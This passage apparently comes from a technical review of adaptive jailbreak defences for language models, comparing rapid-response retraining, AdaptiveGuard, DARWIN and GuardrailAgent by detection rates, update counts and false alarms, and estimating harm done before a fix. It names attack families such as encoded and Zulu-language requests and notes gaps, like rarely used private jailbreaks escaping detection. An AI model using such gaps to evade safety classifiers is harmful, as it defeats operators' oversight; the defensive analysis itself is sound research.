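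The variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody tuned them against the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence adapts may find ways to exploit it.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly with the fine-tuned classifier. But those prompts came from a version of WildChat without inappropriate content, and WildChat also supplied the harmless training examples. Borderline questions and harmless requests in the same wrappers as the attacks would be a harder test.

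### Automatic updates

Peng and colleagues assume that something else finds the first example of a new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) both detects unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. Its classifier, a small language model with 137 million parameters, compares each prompt's activations with the averages for familiar safe and unsafe prompts, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if they are far from both. Each flagged prompt then triggers a small update to the classifier.

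In a test on ten attack types, the system flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%. This implies that it also wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the familiar prompts. The task was easier than it sounds, because the comparison set contained only ordinary safe and unsafe requests, with no unusual harmless ones. Yang and colleagues had also limited the main training data to prompts under 100 characters, so length alone may distinguish many jailbreaks. The system had learned what unfamiliar prompts look like from 17,176 other jailbreaks, though it had no labelled examples of the test attacks.

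For each attack type, the researchers then updated the classifier one prompt at a time and measured detection on 50 other prompts. The classifier reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, took 4 to 44, with a median of 4.

Encoded requests and requests in Zulu took longer to learn than attacks with a fixed template. One likely reason is that a template puts the same recognisable text into every prompt, while an encoded request has little fixed wording to learn. In another test, one classifier learned all ten types in sequence, moving on from each when it detected 95% of that type. It ended with detection rates of 86% on one encoding, 92% on Zulu and 100% on the other eight types. When it trained on all the available examples, it reached 100% on every type.

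Every prompt in the update test was a jailbreak that the system had already flagged correctly, so these results only show how well it learns after it notices an attack. A live system would also flag some harmless prompts. If it mistook a harmless question in Zulu for an attack and learned from it, it might start blocking Zulu speakers, so a person or an automated check has to review flagged prompts before the system learns from them.

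Updates can also make a classifier worse on familiar prompts. Yang and colleagues report an F1 score of 85% on these prompts after the updates, almost the same as before. The updates seem to have done little harm, but the score is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because about two thirds of the prompts were unsafe. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 80%. As with the patched version of MTK, an operator should retest all families after each update.

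More recent work tries to rely less on flagged prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that AdaptiveGuard never adapts to harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic, because such content doesn't trigger an update. The paper's system searches live traffic for the classifier's failures and needs people to confirm only a few of them.

*DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a classifier without waiting for real attackers, using an automated adversary that keeps developing new attack strategies. It reports an average detection rate of 95.0% on nine safety benchmarks. This rate doesn't account for false alarms, and the method prepares the classifier only for strategies similar to ones the adversary has found.

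Learning can also take far more than two examples. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) started with a system that had no prior preparation and tested it on more than ten attack strategies. The system's detection performance rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after an average of 90 adversarial prompts. This result isn't directly comparable with AdaptiveGuard's, because AdaptiveGuard began with a trained classifier and learned one attack type at a time.

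### Time and harm before the fix

The approaches differ in what has to arrive before they can act, and in what the operator must provide.

| Approach | What has to arrive first | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Detect | Nothing | Harmless inputs that resemble real traffic |
| Persist-3 | Several attacks from the new source, close together | Examples of each known source, and a way to isolate attack prompts |
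| Self-training | Attacks similar enough to known ones to label correctly | A month or so of human labels |
| Active monitoring | A harmful answer | Computation for the ten test requests, and analysts |
| Rapid Response | One successful example of each strategy | A way to find it, and time to generate variants and retrain |
| AdaptiveGuard | Usually a few prompts that it flags as unfamiliar | A check that they are really attacks |

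Most of these studies measure how many examples a defence needs, but the damage depends on how long the attack keeps working. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 40 harmful answers a day, the operator takes ten days to notice it, and retraining takes two more. The jailbreak will have produced 480 harmful answers by the time retraining ends. Retraining in an hour instead of two days would prevent about 78 of them, while noticing the attack in five days instead of ten would prevent 200. Faster retraining therefore prevents less harm than faster detection, unless the operator already notices attacks very quickly.

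How soon an operator notices a jailbreak depends on who finds it. Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report new attacks and monitoring for jailbreaks. They expect monitoring to help most if the people who find jailbreaks are mainly well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of malicious users. A jailbreak that spreads on a public forum will probably attract attention within days. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it rarely may never send enough prompts for Persist-3 to raise an alarm, and nobody else will report it.

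Peng and colleagues also stress that rapid response suits low-stakes failures. A fix within days can prevent most of the damage if an attacker needs many answers over several weeks to do serious harm, or if people usually try a new jailbreak on mild requests before dangerous ones. But if a single answer could enable a disaster, an operator can't wait for an attack to succeed before responding. It would have to block uncertain requests on that topic and accept more false alarms, or hold back the answers until a slower check has finished.
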